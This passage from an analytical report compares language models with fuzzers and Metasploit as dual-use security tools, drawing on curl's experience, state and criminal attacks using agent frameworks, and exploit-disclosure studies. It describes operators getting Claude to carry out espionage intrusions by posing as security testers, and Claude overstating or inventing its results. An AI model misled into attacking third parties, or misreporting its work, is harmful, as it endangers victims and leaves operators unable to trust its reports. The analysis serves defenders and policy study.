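Searches of real software suggest that weaker models can find many flaws, though perhaps not the same ones. Mozilla found what it called an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 before it had access to Mythos Preview. Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The tests described earlier leave little doubt that Mythos was better than its contemporaries at writing exploits. Its advantage at finding flaws is less certain because nobody has published a large search in which several models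 had the same code, tools and budget.

### What happened at curl

Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has published the most detailed account from a maintainer. In 2025 and early 2026, the project received so many poor AI-written reports that it closed its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, on 1 February 2026. Such reports take little effort to write, but volunteers have to work out why each one is wrong.

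The reports improved sharply in March. By April, 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the poor AI reports arrived. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. Better models are a likely reason, although the end of payments may also have discouraged people who sent reports for easy money. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including GStreamer and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll they had seen the same trend.

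Handling accurate reports became a new burden for maintainers. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg writes that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had become worried about his hours. The last high-severity vulnerability in curl dated from October 2023, and all those found since had been of low or medium severity.

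*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an underwhelming result from Mythos Preview. Someone with access to the model scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, the curl team accepted one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false positives.

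Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. But he acknowledged that those tools went first, when there were more easy bugs to find. The scan also checked its findings by rereading the source code, which is a weaker test than running the program to make it fail. The scan found little, but it was a single search of an unusually well-tested project, so it is not a good measure of the model's limits.

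Results from the earlier AI tools are more useful for a comparison with fuzzing. By September 2025, curl had been using OSS-Fuzz and several conventional code analysers for years. That month, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl team more than 200 possible problems, which he had found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath. The team made about 50 fixes from this first list and dismissed the rest as false, trivial or debatable.

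Stenberg thinks ZeroPath found so many problems mainly because it examined code that other tools rarely reach. People can build curl with many combinations of optional parts, and a fuzzer tests only the combination that someone has built. An AI tool can read the code for all of them. It can also detect code that contradicts its comments or the rules of an internet protocol, even when the error doesn't cause a crash.

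Curl's later results from Anthropic's OSS Scanner were mixed. Of 45 findings reported as vulnerabilities, the team accepted five (11%) and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so about 91% were real problems. Three weren't bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but thought they labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

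### Repair and the comparison with fuzzing

A maintainer who receives a security report has to confirm the problem, judge how serious it is, write and test a fix, and find out which versions contain the flaw. The maintainer then publishes an advisory and often has a long exchange with the person who reported the flaw. Language models can now draft a patch and produce a test case, which saves some of this work. But Stenberg says the suggested patches are usually not complete fixes and the reports are far too long.

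Mozilla needed over 100 people to write and review the code for its 2026 fixes. Most open-source projects have far fewer people. Anthropic said in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic's own reviewers can't keep up either. In October, the company named human validation as the bottleneck. At their average pace since May, outside firms would need roughly three years to review the candidates that remained in November, even if the models found no more. This estimate excludes candidates already sent directly to maintainers.

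Companies that scan their own code can patch it faster than open-source maintainers can. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. These companies have paid staff who can change the code without waiting for a volunteer. The flaws may also have been easier to fix, but Anthropic doesn't compare their difficulty.

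Large-scale fuzzing also created a lot of work for maintainers. By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped to find and fix 13,000 vulnerabilities, or about 30 a week since 2016, plus more than 100 other bugs a week. Maintainers have recently been patching about 23 flaws reported by Anthropic a week, which is close to OSS-Fuzz's rate for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic was sending about 150 reports a week, so unfixed ones piled up. Anthropic's programme is also much newer and is only one of several sources of AI reports, which add to the work that OSS-Fuzz still creates.

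Fuzzer and AI reports also require different work from maintainers, which the weekly averages don't reflect. Projects choose to join OSS-Fuzz, which groups similar crashes and sends reports that are easy to confirm. Many AI reports come from strangers, and different people often report the same flaw in different words. Some concern a rule, and only someone who knows the project can decide whether the software is meant to enforce it. But a good AI report explains the cause of a bug, while a fuzzer leaves the maintainer to find it.

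A published fix reveals the flaw it repairs, and attackers can exploit that flaw until users install the fix. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Epoch AI showed in October 2026 that an open-weight model could turn public Firefox fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users. Mozilla has shortened its release cycle since September, so users get its fixes sooner.

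Stenberg mentions a suggestion that AI bug reports will follow the pattern of fuzzing, with a rush of old bugs and then a plateau within a few years. Fuzzing tended to find many of a project's old bugs soon after the project joined OSS-Fuzz. Curl's results partly fit this pattern, since the first AI tools found far more bugs than the Mythos scan that followed. But OSS Scanner still found five vulnerabilities a few months later. Each new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and developers keep adding new code, so maintainers' workload may rise several more times before it settles.

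## What has been observed in real attacks

Unlike tests of what language models can do, reports of real attacks describe what people have done with them. These reports are incomplete because attackers hide their work and many victims say nothing. Investigators also see only part of each attack, and different kinds of investigators see different parts.

| Source | What it can see | What it can miss |
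|---|---|---|
| AI company | Customers' requests and its own model's replies | Other models, work that people do by hand, and some of what happens on the victim's network |
| Security company investigating a break-in | Traffic, files and exploits that the attacker left behind | How the attacker found a flaw, and whether a model helped |
| Government agency | Reports from many victims, and sometimes secret intelligence | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
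| Scan of the internet | Copies of an attack tool that are reachable online | Who runs each copy, and copies behind firewalls |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

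Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operators got Claude to do this work by posing as employees of security companies that were testing defences.

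Anthropic based its estimate on the number and speed of the requests. At the busiest times there were thousands, several every second, which is too fast for a person to have typed them. This is good evidence of automation but a weak basis for an exact percentage. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so work that people did elsewhere may be missing from the total. The estimate also measures how much of the work was automated, not how much of the skill came from the model. A fuzzer performs nearly all the actions needed to find a crash, but a person may have written the harness and has to judge the result.

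The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools for penetration testing, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. Its own programming was mainly to connect these tools to Claude. Anthropic lists types of tool without naming products, so it's unclear whether Metasploit was among them. Claude also found weaknesses in individual targets and wrote code to exploit them, which is normal work for a penetration tester. Anthropic doesn't describe any previously unknown flaw in software that other organisations use.

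Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Peng and colleagues also saw agents report incorrect flags in their tests. Anthropic called this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it may be less of one for the models of late 2026.

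Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing so few details. The company named no victims and released no traces of the attack, such as network addresses or files, for other organisations to look for in their own records, so outsiders couldn't check how large or how automated the campaign was. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story, because it sells Claude for cyber defence and its report recommends that security teams use AI, but it also had to admit that Claude had helped spies.

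### The rise in attacks since September 2026

The group in Anthropic's report had to build its own software to connect a model to attack tools. By late 2026, anyone could download such software for free. On 24 November 2026, the UK's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which warns about what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, scaffolds that developers built for authorised security testing and that attackers now also use. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attacker a foothold for later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

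The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. But an agent works faster than a person, tries everything and is cheap to run against many targets at once. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, although future ones may be quieter. The NCSC thought that standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

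The NCSC was seeing ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026, more than any other framework. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes a 13 November alert in which the FBI said that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. Some of their intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The alert, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

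Attackers could connect ARTEX to almost any model, but the FBI found that they mostly used cheap Chinese ones, above all DeepSeek's Flash models. They evidently didn't need models nearly as capable as those that finished Zero Energy. Some attackers paid nothing for access. Greig reports that Amazon found groups stealing customers' access keys for AI models and using them to search for more keys. The prices per exploit that researchers report don't apply to these groups.

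On 22 September, two months before the NCSC's warning, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was the reporter's summary, not a quotation from the NCSC. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published on 3 November, reported that the Linux kernel project had patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month and that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

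The statements don't necessarily conflict. The September statement came at the start of the period that the NCSC later described, and victims often take weeks to discover and report a break-in. The earlier statements also cover all attacks, while the later one covers only those that involve AI. If a country suffers 1,000 attacks a month and the number involving AI grows from 10 to 50, AI-assisted attacks rise fivefold, but the total rises by at most 4%, and not at all if the same attackers have just changed tools.

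The "marked rise" was reported without a figure. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) extended the warning from ARTEX to other AI frameworks and said that attackers had been using them against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that the notice names no victims and gives no count of incidents, and that people still choose the targets. The FBI calls the AI in these attacks "super intelligence", but many attackers used cheap models, so the term should not be taken as a measure of the models' capability.

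Internet scans come closest to a count of attackers. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers identified 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed online. About 90% of them first appeared after the developer removed the program from GitHub in October, when other people already had copies. A security company found only about 1,600 panels in early November, but the larger figure includes every panel seen between June and late November, some of which may have since disappeared. Neither figure is the number of attackers, because some panels belong to researchers and professional testers, more of whom probably tried the program after news of the attacks. Many attackers also keep their panels behind firewalls, where scans can't find them.

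### What the NCSC expects

The NCSC bases its forecasts on a wider range of evidence than any company has, though outsiders can't check the classified part. According to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its assessments combine classified intelligence with information from industry, academic research and public sources.

In its annual review for 2026, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, the agency expects AI to let attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. According to Martin's report of 3 November, the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and expects China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to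 mean a chance of roughly 80% to 90%.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, predicted in June that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. The attacks the NCSC described five months later already looked like a smaller version of this. In December, when AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the strongest models changes the risk for every organisation.

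### The European Commission

The European Commission is the best-known victim of an AI-assisted attack so far. It detected the attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The Commission told the public only on 19 November, after POLITICO had reported it. This was the first time the European Union had reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

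A European Commission spokesperson said that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, but declined to name the tool or the attackers, or to assess the scale of the attack. Martin (2026) writes in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that POLITICO identified the tool as ARTEX and attributed this finding to the EU's cybersecurity service. The Commission has not confirmed that identification.

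The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. Some of the disruption occurred because the Commission took several services offline as a precaution. Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand.

The attackers used an AI tool against a major institution in October and caused disruption. Without details of the attack, nobody outside the investigation can judge how much the tool helped or whether an attacker without it would have failed. The Commission had already disclosed two other cyber incidents in 2026, in January and March, which officials have not linked to the October attack.

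### Exploits for unknown flaws

Most of these attacks used weaknesses that defenders already understood. Investigators have also reported a few zero-day exploits that they attribute to AI, but the kind of evidence differs greatly from case to case.

In May 2026 Google reported that a group of criminals had obtained an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web page. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes the exploit as a way to bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. It worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Google alerted the developers before the criminals could carry out their planned mass attack.

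An ordinary fuzzer would not have reported the flaw, which was a logic error. A programmer had built in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the program's own login rules.

SC Media's *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild* says Google had "high confidence" that a language model wrote the exploit or helped write it. Google inferred this from the code, which contained tutorial-style explanatory comments, a severity score that a model had apparently invented, and a tidy textbook layout.

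The invented score is probably the best of these clues, since a criminal has little reason to grade a flaw's severity in private code, and models are known to make up such details. Neat code with helpful comments is weaker evidence because careful programmers write it too. All three clues come from how the exploit was written, so they don't show who found the flaw. A person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. An attacker could also hide the use of a model by deleting the comments and the score, which would remove most of the evidence.

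Amazon had much better evidence for a case it made public in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), an attacker had left the control panel of an agent framework called Cairn on the internet without a password. Amazon's investigators could read the operator's instructions and a record of the agents' actions, so they didn't have to guess from the style of the code.

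The agents attacked universities in East Asia in September. As Zorz (2026) recounts in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, the operator supplied a list of targets and a goal, and the agents chose their own methods. They tried familiar techniques for almost a day without success, including more than 30,000 username and password combinations at one university. Then they found a previously unknown flaw in an open-source program for labelling medical scans, and went from exploring the program to exploiting the flaw in about 11 minutes.

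The 11-minute figure, somewhat like the $50 figure for the OpenBSD run, leaves out the long search that came before. It is still a remarkably short time for finding and using an unknown flaw in a live attack. But the program was a much easier target than OpenBSD or Firefox. It required no login by default, and its flaw was of a type that security specialists have known about for decades. The case therefore doesn't show that attackers' agents can find flaws in well-tested software.

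Amazon linked the attack to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the instructions, the time settings and the choice of targets. It did not establish that a government was behind the attack. Amazon also believes, but has not confirmed, that the attacker used the same flaw against a second university. It was the fourth security company in about two months to report attacks that used Cairn.

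The Amazon case involved a flaw that nobody had reported, yet the NCSC said a few days later that attackers were exploiting nothing "new or novel". The NCSC was describing incidents it had seen itself, and may not have known of this one. It may also have meant that the kinds of weakness were familiar, which was true in the Amazon case.

In a third report, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Markovic (2026) writes that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found an AI framework exploiting public, already patched flaws in real attacks without human input. Xiao and colleagues timed the same task, exploiting patched flaws, in the laboratory. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, adds that Google sees both state-backed groups and criminals adopting frameworks with several agents to speed up their intrusions.

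### How quickly attackers exploit known flaws

Individual cases can't show whether attackers in general have become faster, so researchers measure the time to exploit, the gap between the day a flaw becomes public and the first known attack that uses it. In Mandiant's 2020 study, the gap was usually a month or more. UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure* reports that it had "shrunk to days" by May 2025, when the NCSC published its assessment of the AI threat up to 2027. The NCSC expected AI to shorten it further.

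Most of that fall happened too early for language models to have caused it. The espionage campaign that Anthropic described as the first of its kind took place four months after the NCSC's assessment. Even in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could seldom exploit the flaws it had found in Firefox. Attackers can also save time without language models, by copying an exploit that a researcher has published or running a Metasploit module as soon as somebody contributes one.

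The average time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation can also fall because more of the flaws are zero-days, even if attackers work no faster. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year. Five are zero-days, which were attacked before they were public and so count as zero days, and the other five take 20 days each, so the average is ten days. If eight of the next year's ten flaws are zero-days, the average drops to four days, although exploiting a published flaw still takes 20.

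Counts of exploited flaws have a different weakness, which is that they don't measure how often each flaw is used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, for example, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Each flaw adds one entry to the list, whether attackers use it against one organisation or ten thousand. The list would therefore barely reflect the rise that the NCSC describes, in which agents exploit old flaws faster and in more places.

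The list could also grow while attackers' abilities stay the same. If attackers exploit 1% of all published flaws, and the number published each month rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the number exploited rises from 10 to 30. AI would contribute to such a rise because defenders and researchers use it to find flaws, and their fixes show attackers where to look.

The rise in AI-assisted attacks began soon after ARTEX appeared, and the attackers mostly used inexpensive models, so the release of a free, convenient program may have mattered as much as any improvement in the models. Metasploit had a similar effect when it made existing exploits available to people who couldn't write them. Better detection may have added to the apparent rise, since investigators now know what these noisy frameworks look like. Hacking was also common before ARTEX existed. The NCSC counted 200 attacks by hostile states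 on Britain's critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026, before ARTEX was released.

A more informative measure would be the time between a patch and the first attack, counting only flaws for which nobody had published an exploit. Copying published exploits could not explain a drop in that time, although better organised attackers still could.

### Operators of tools or finders of flaws

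Based on published evidence, attackers have so far used models mainly to operate existing tools. They did so in the 2025 espionage campaign and in nearly everything the NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026. Less often, they have used models to write new exploits for patched flaws. There is clear evidence of an attacker's agent finding a new flaw in shared software in only one case, the attack on the East Asian universities. The exploit that Google reported in May may be another.

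New flaws probably make up a larger share than these reports suggest, because investigators are much more likely to see a model operating tools than searching for flaws. An agent that scans a network and tries thousands of passwords leaves records on the victim's computers. An attacker looking for a zero-day can search privately on a copy of the software, with an agent, with a fuzzer or by hand, so the victim sees at most the finished exploit. Amazon learned how its attacker had found the flaw only because the operator forgot to set a password.

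Attackers also have little need for new flaws while old ones still work. According to Martin's November report on the NCSC's annual review, even government-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had patches. A zero-day loses much of its value once a victim discovers it, so a group that has one may save it for a target it can't reach any other way. Attackers may therefore not start using models to find flaws on a large scale until defenders have closed the easier routes.

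## What the comparison implies for dual-use risk

Fuzzers, Metasploit and language models are all dual-use tools, useful for both protecting and attacking systems. Fuzzers and Metasploit worried people when they were new, but both became standard tools for defenders. Whether language models will too depends on how closely they resemble these older tools.

### The argument from precedent

Metasploit got a hostile reception. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalls that most people who responded to version 1.0 called it a terrible idea or so badly made that he should give it up. eWeek's *Open-Source Exploit Tool* reports that when the library had 35 exploits, a researcher at one presentation worried that "script kiddies", people who run attack programs they don't understand, would use it to take over other people's machines. Dr. Dobb's reported that a former Microsoft employee publicly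 called Moore "spawn of the devil".

Moore replied that defenders need exploits too. In CRN's *Is The Metasploit Hacking Tool Too Good?*, he argued that without exploit code, penetration testers can't do their jobs and administrators have to trust that a patch worked. Developers of intrusion-detection systems also need the code to write reliable signatures, the patterns that identify a known attack.

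Some critics of Metasploit softened their views over time. In TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, written about ten years after the first release, security expert Marcus Ranum compared Metasploit to arming stone throwers among people who live in glass houses. But he had come to think that attacks and defences evolve together, because easier attacks push owners to protect their systems.

A harder test came in 2017 with WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and locked people's files for ransom. It used EternalBlue, an exploit that a hacking group had leaked from the US National Security Agency. A researcher had recorded the exploit's network traffic, and Metasploit's public repository held a copy. Rapid7, which owns Metasploit, removed the recording after a blogger suggested that the attackers might have used it. Rapid7 (2017) said it knew of no Metasploit code in WannaCry and argued that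 the benefits of sharing such techniques generally outweigh the risk, though it was defending its own product.

Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers. When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, others feared that the tools would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. But fuzzers now protect much of the world's open-source software. The researchers expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, since developers will be able to fix bugs before they release new code. In the short term, attackers could gain more if AI companies release their models carelessly, and the transition may be "tumultuous" even if they are careful.

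Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, is more confident. He writes that people raised the same fear about Metasploit, fuzzing and Kali Linux (a ready-made collection of security tools), and that the argument that they help defenders won each time because it was correct. TrustedSec also compares the excitement about Mythos to the years when Metasploit contained working browser exploits, and thinks most organisations should worry more about stolen passwords and old unpatched equipment.

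The precedent is stronger for fuzzers than for Metasploit. OSS-Fuzz has helped to fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities, which attackers can no longer use once they are fixed. Nobody has a comparable count for Metasploit. Its popularity with defenders shows that it is useful to them, but they might need it partly because attackers have it too. Research on what happens after someone publishes an exploit is a better test.

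### Does publishing exploits lead to more attacks?

*Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) looked for traces of Metasploit in four years of records from honeypots, computers set up to attract and record attacks. The honeypots were at about 50 sites in 30 countries. The researchers ran Metasploit's exploits against a copy of a honeypot, noted the traffic each produced, and searched the records for similar traffic.

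Attacks peaked the day after a new module appeared and died down within a day or two. The researchers had expected a slower rise and fall, as news of the module spread among script kiddies. They concluded that the attackers were well-organised people who watched for new modules and immediately tried them on as many machines as possible.

The researchers' method partly guaranteed this result. The lab traffic matched about 19,000 groups of recorded attacks, many of them unrelated to Metasploit. For the main analysis, they kept only about 700 groups, all with their busiest day within five days of a module's release. This filter guaranteed a peak near the release date, but it doesn't explain why the peak was so narrow. The study also can't show how many modules attackers ignored.

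Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared telling everyone about a software flaw at once with telling the software's maker first. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. When researchers told everyone at once, attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, the authors suggest that defenders also reacted faster.

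The effect of early disclosure was larger in periods when people reported many vulnerabilities, perhaps because security staff were busy. If that still holds, the large number of AI-discovered flaws in 2026 could make early disclosure more harmful than it was then.

A later study, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), gives less support for publishing exploit code. It covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using data on 13 million devices at nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, the first known attack came an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations also took longer to patch these flaws, averaging 63 days compared with 53 for the others.

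About 6.5% of all the flaws had public exploit code, 3.7% had been used in attacks, and 1.3% were in both groups. So attackers used 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of those without it. Among the flaws attackers used, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much activity.

These differences are too large to ignore, but they don't show how much of the extra activity the code caused. People tend to write exploits for flaws in popular software, and attackers would want to use those flaws anyway. Kenna Security's *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?* reports that a flaw's chance of being exploited rises from 3.7% to 37.1% if it has a "weaponized" exploit, such as a Metasploit module, but this figure has the same problem. The 3.7% baseline comes from *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), an observational study that recorded which flaws had such exploits.

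Earlier detection could also explain some of the 98-day difference. The Cyentia Institute itself points out that defenders with a copy of an exploit may recognise attacks sooner.

Closing every public exploit library would also fail to prevent many attacks. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that about two-thirds of the exploitation in the same study involved no known public code, though some attacks need none.

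These studies suggest that publishing exploits makes attacks start sooner and probably makes them more widespread. Their conclusions differ on whether publication also helps defenders enough to offset the harm.

### What happened when defenders got the model first

Project Glasswing provided a different kind of test, because a group of large companies had Claude Mythos Preview months before most others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 Glasswing members with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models, and with 26 large firms from other countries.

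Relative to the Chinese firms, Glasswing members more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. Attackers could have used the additional disclosures, but Mosk found no sign that they did. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the members' newly disclosed flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited therefore fell by about two-thirds relative to the 26 firms. This isn't evidence that attacks became rarer. If attackers exploit two of 100 disclosed flaws one month and two of 200 the next, the share halves but the number of exploited flaws stays the same.

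Mosk also looked for a fall in the number of zero-day attacks, which would have shown that defenders were finding flaws just before attackers could use them. Mosk found none, but attackers had probably prepared most of those attacks before April. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate change in the number of exploited flaws in either direction, although it does rule out a doubling.

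This is encouraging for defenders, within limits. Attackers didn't have Mythos Preview, and the firms involved are among the best at issuing patches. Mosk also counted flaws rather than victims, and the comparison with the 26 firms includes only flaws published by May 2026, months before the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks.

### Where the precedent may fail

One reason the precedent of the older tools could be misleading is that language models require less skill. Metasploit lets beginners run exploits they don't understand, but only ones that someone skilled has already written. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and found a complete, working one the next morning.

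But these were engineers at the company that made the model, and the report doesn't mention how many such nights produced nothing. A criminal also needs to choose victims, avoid detection and make money from the break-in. Spy agencies and large criminal groups already had people who could write exploits, so the greatest change may be for attackers with moderate skill. Metasploit had already given such people ready-made exploits on a large scale. By its tenth year, it had about 65,000 different downloaders in a typical month, according to TechTarget.

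Language models can also find flaws that haven't been catalogued. An organisation that installs every patch is safe from nearly all of Metasploit's exploits, but not from an agent that finds a new flaw. Fuzzers are the better precedent here because they also find new flaws, and developers have used them to fix thousands. Developers can use agents the same way, and they usually have the source code and can search it before release.

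This reply applies only to software that somebody maintains. Many of the exploited flaws in Mosk's Chinese group were in routers and cameras, which attackers take over in large numbers. If a manufacturer has stopped issuing updates for a device, a newly discovered flaw in it helps only attackers.

Exploits written by a language model agent may also be harder to detect than Metasploit modules. Everyone who uses a given module runs much the same code, so a defender can study it and write a signature. An agent can write a new exploit each time, and it may not match any existing signature.

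Signatures were never as quick or complete as this suggests. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) reports that, for 33 flaws, a public exploit appeared a median of 22 days before the first published detection rule. Defenders can also look for what an attack does instead of what its code looks like. Two very different exploits for one flaw have to trigger the same mistake, and both may then start a program or open a connection that the victim's computer records. The same researchers found that ordinary security logs would capture such events for about 60% of nearly 15,000 public exploits and miss the rest.

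When attackers can turn a patch into an exploit faster, defenders have less time to install the patch. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under an hour. In the Cyentia data, organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP business software.

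Attackers were often faster than defenders even before agents could write exploits. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites an analysis of 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and used in attacks, which found an average time to exploit of five days. The usual advice therefore still applies, but is more urgent. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A hospital that has to test each change to its equipment probably can't patch that quickly, though a browser that updates itself can.

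The precedent of fuzzers and Metasploit is least useful for judging agents that act on their own, as some did in AISI's July incident. A careful tester can confine an agent to a closed network, but a criminal may not care who else it attacks.

### Can attackers use AI more freely?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks this difference in freedom is a problem for defenders. His *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) begins with the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem and defence a political one.

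As Martin summarises the argument, an attacker gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Automated tools do well with such signals. A defender often has none, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an intruder nobody has noticed.

A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

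For now, Chismon advises organisations to start by using agents for low-risk tasks, such as summarising reports about threats. Before automating anything else, he says, they should consider how many systems an action affects, how important those systems are, how much damage it could do, how predictable it is and whether they can undo it. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system in which agents will find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

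The argument is strong for live networks but weaker for software development. A developer works on a copy of the program, can check that a patch stops a crash and that the existing tests still pass, and can discard a bad patch before it reaches customers. Most defensive successes with AI so far, such as Mozilla's, have come from this kind of work.

A patch protects a system only after someone installs it, and installing it means changing a live system. The advice to patch within hours therefore conflicts with the need for a person to consider each change. Automatic updates that are easy to reverse would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

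### Proofs that software is secure

Language models may help defenders with formal verification, which neither fuzzers nor Metasploit can do. In formal verification, someone states a security property mathematically and writes a proof that a program has it. Separate software, called a proof checker, then checks each step. The proof covers every input its assumptions allow, whereas a fuzzer that finds nothing after a billion inputs may have missed one that exposes a flaw.

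Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. One set of proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size.

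Proofs also give defenders the clear signal of success that Chismon says they usually lack. The proof checker accepts or rejects each proof, so an agent can keep trying without a person reading every attempt.

However, a proof guarantees only the property it proves. A program without memory errors can still show a customer someone else's invoice. The RISC-V proofs also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs below the size limit. Attackers can use the same methods to look for flaws, since a failed attempt at a proof may show where a program goes wrong. But unlike fuzzing, a proof that a program has no flaw of a certain kind guarantees that even a better model can't find one within the proof's limits.

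### Who can control each tool

The three tools also differ in how much control their makers keep.

| | Metasploit | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | Anyone | Customers whom the developer accepts | Anyone with suitable computers |
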